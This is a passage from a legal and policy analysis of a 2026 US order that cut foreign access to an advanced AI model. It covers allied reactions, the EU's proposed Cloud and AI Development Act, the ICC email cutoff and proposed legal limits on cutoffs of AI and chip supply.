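The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. Rose and colleagues report that several delegations discussed a way around it with American officials, mainly Lutnick. Selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would get access to the most advanced American models. Chancellor Merz of Germany hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that France worried about denying such models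 to allies that needed them to protect energy, water and health networks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nothing definite came of the meeting. The first exemptions followed nine days later and went to American organisations.

No government is known to have publicly called the order unlawful. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that European politicians objected on other grounds. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, warned against relying on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Both were arguing for European alternatives.

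This silence is only modest evidence of what states think the law is. Lawyers usually treat a failure to protest as acceptance only if it lasts and the situation called for a protest. The controls lasted 18 days, and allies who wanted the models back had good reason not to start by accusing the United States of breaking the law. Still, their reaction fits the older pattern, in which governments resent a refusal to supply and treat it as a matter for negotiation.

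A system of trusted partners could produce the demand that was missing in June. CEPA warns that access would become a privilege that Washington could grant or remove at will, so allies would compete for a place on the list of partners. Some conditions for joining would be ordinary terms of supply, such as guarding the model against theft or not passing it to a country under embargo. But if Washington removed a country from the list and told it to scrap its digital tax before rejoining, Washington would be demanding a change in a matter that the country has the right to decide for itself. A list would also let Washington cut off one country at a time, which the June order could not do.

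### The EU's proposed cloud law

On 3 June, before the Anthropic episode, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch." She was speaking at the launch of the package of measures that included the cloud law.

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) aims to expand European computing and reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. Three non-EU companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. The Commission lists "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" that could disrupt services as one of the dangers. It wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

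The proposal would rate cloud services at four levels of independence from foreign control. The lowest would require the provider to be established in the Union and to keep customers' data there, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The top two would exclude any provider controlled by a company or government outside the Union, according to Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026). Each member state would assess which level each public service needs.

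The act was still a proposal on 18 November, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Several European organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) criticises it for the opposite reason, predicting that it will "preserve the status quo".

Chavez doubts that ownership rules can do much to protect against a cutoff, because a European company may still run its service on American chips, software and updates. State B owns its data centre but has the same weakness. Only the highest of the four levels, which Chavez describes as full control of the supply chain, would remove this dependence, and Europe does not make accelerators that could replace the American ones.

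In late June the Union joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an alliance around the AI supply chain. Roberto Viola, the Union's most senior official for digital policy, travelled to Washington to sign, and his main request was assured access to advanced American chips and models. He came home "empty-handed", according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. The Union received informal guarantees that it would not have to copy American export controls on chips, but none on supply. Pax Silica therefore gives its members no promise of supply to invoke if Washington cuts them off again.

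### The International Criminal Court's email

Unlike the June order, earlier US sanctions had a named target, Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States imposed them over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost his email account, which Microsoft hosted. As Chavez recounts, Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. Microsoft later corrected that testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose service altogether.

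In this case Washington singled out Khan in response to a particular official decision. If it wanted the court to withdraw the warrant, its action was closer to extortion than the Anthropic order was, judging by what is known about that order. But it may have been retribution if the aim was to punish Khan, and the Tallinn Manual does not treat retribution as coercion.

But the ICC is an international organisation, and the customary rule against intervention protects states. The ICC would have to rely on other law, such as agreements that protect its staff and work. Its member states could argue, less directly, that they chose to set up the court and give it certain powers, and that outside pressure on its prosecutor interferes with that choice. This is plausible, since a state's foreign policy belongs to its reserved domain, but judges would have to treat harm to an organisation as coercion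 of every state that joined it.

The email episode is more useful as evidence of how a cutoff can work. Washington did not need to order Microsoft to close an account, because it had made dealing with Khan unlawful for American companies and they feared the penalties. A government in A's position could similarly put B's health ministry on a sanctions list and leave the chip maker to conclude that it could no longer renew the ministry's licences. The sanctions would still be A's act, but B might find it harder to prove which consequences A intended.

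### Promises not to cut off

Reiners thinks Europeans' fears about the June order were overblown. He argues that it was a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, and that export controls were the only tool officials had at hand. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so in ways less damaging to its own most profitable companies.

He is probably right about the motive, and his account supports the conclusion that the order was not intervention. His point about self-inflicted damage is less reassuring for the future. The order harmed Anthropic so much partly because the company could not tell foreigners from Americans. If AI companies build reliable nationality checks, perhaps to comply with the next order, a government could cut off a single country and leave everyone else connected.

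Chavez is more concerned with Washington's power to cut off access than with the motive for using it. A government order overrides a company's contracts, so only Washington can guarantee that service will continue. Chavez accepts that Washington will never give up the power entirely and proposes limits on it. Washington could cut off an ally or trusted partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users or stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a model. Except in a narrowly defined emergency, it would have to name its legal authority, give notice and allow time to fix the problem. A full cutoff would be the last resort, and even then systems that run essential public services would stay on.

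Chavez would require the government to justify the breadth of any order aimed at a whole model and to use the narrowest form that works. The June order would probably have failed that condition, because it covered every foreign national in response to one reported jailbreak.

Reiners and Chavez disagree less than their tone suggests, because both want Washington to guarantee access. They differ mainly on why. Reiners thinks a guarantee would calm an exaggerated fear that hurts American exports, while Chavez thinks the fear has a real basis in American law.

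The value of such a promise to State B would depend on its legal form. Chavez suggests testing the limits in the government's AI export programme and later writing them into statute, so that a new president could not cancel them overnight. A statute would bind American officials, but if they ignored it, B could not normally claim on that ground alone that the United States had breached international law. If the two governments put the same limits into a binding agreement, a cutoff for any reason not listed would breach a duty owed to B, and B would not have to prove coercion. Countries that Washington did not consider trusted would gain nothing from either form and would still depend on the general rule against intervention.

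The United States has already promised one buyer, the United Arab Emirates, continued access to American chips as long as the country keeps to agreed security terms. In spring 2026, officials called the promise "ironclad". Chavez points out that it is neither a law nor a general pledge against cutoffs. It also covers only chips, so it did not protect Emirati users when the June order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5.

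The promise could still have legal force. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests, because it had intended to be bound. In the Nicaragua case the same court treated a promise of free elections as merely political. A tribunal would look at the exact words and the setting, and officials use "ironclad" both for legal commitments and for reassurance.

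Chavez mentions a more dependable kind of assurance as a limited precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. A chip with no off-switch would give a buyer of accelerators the same protection, if the buyer could verify that the switch was absent.
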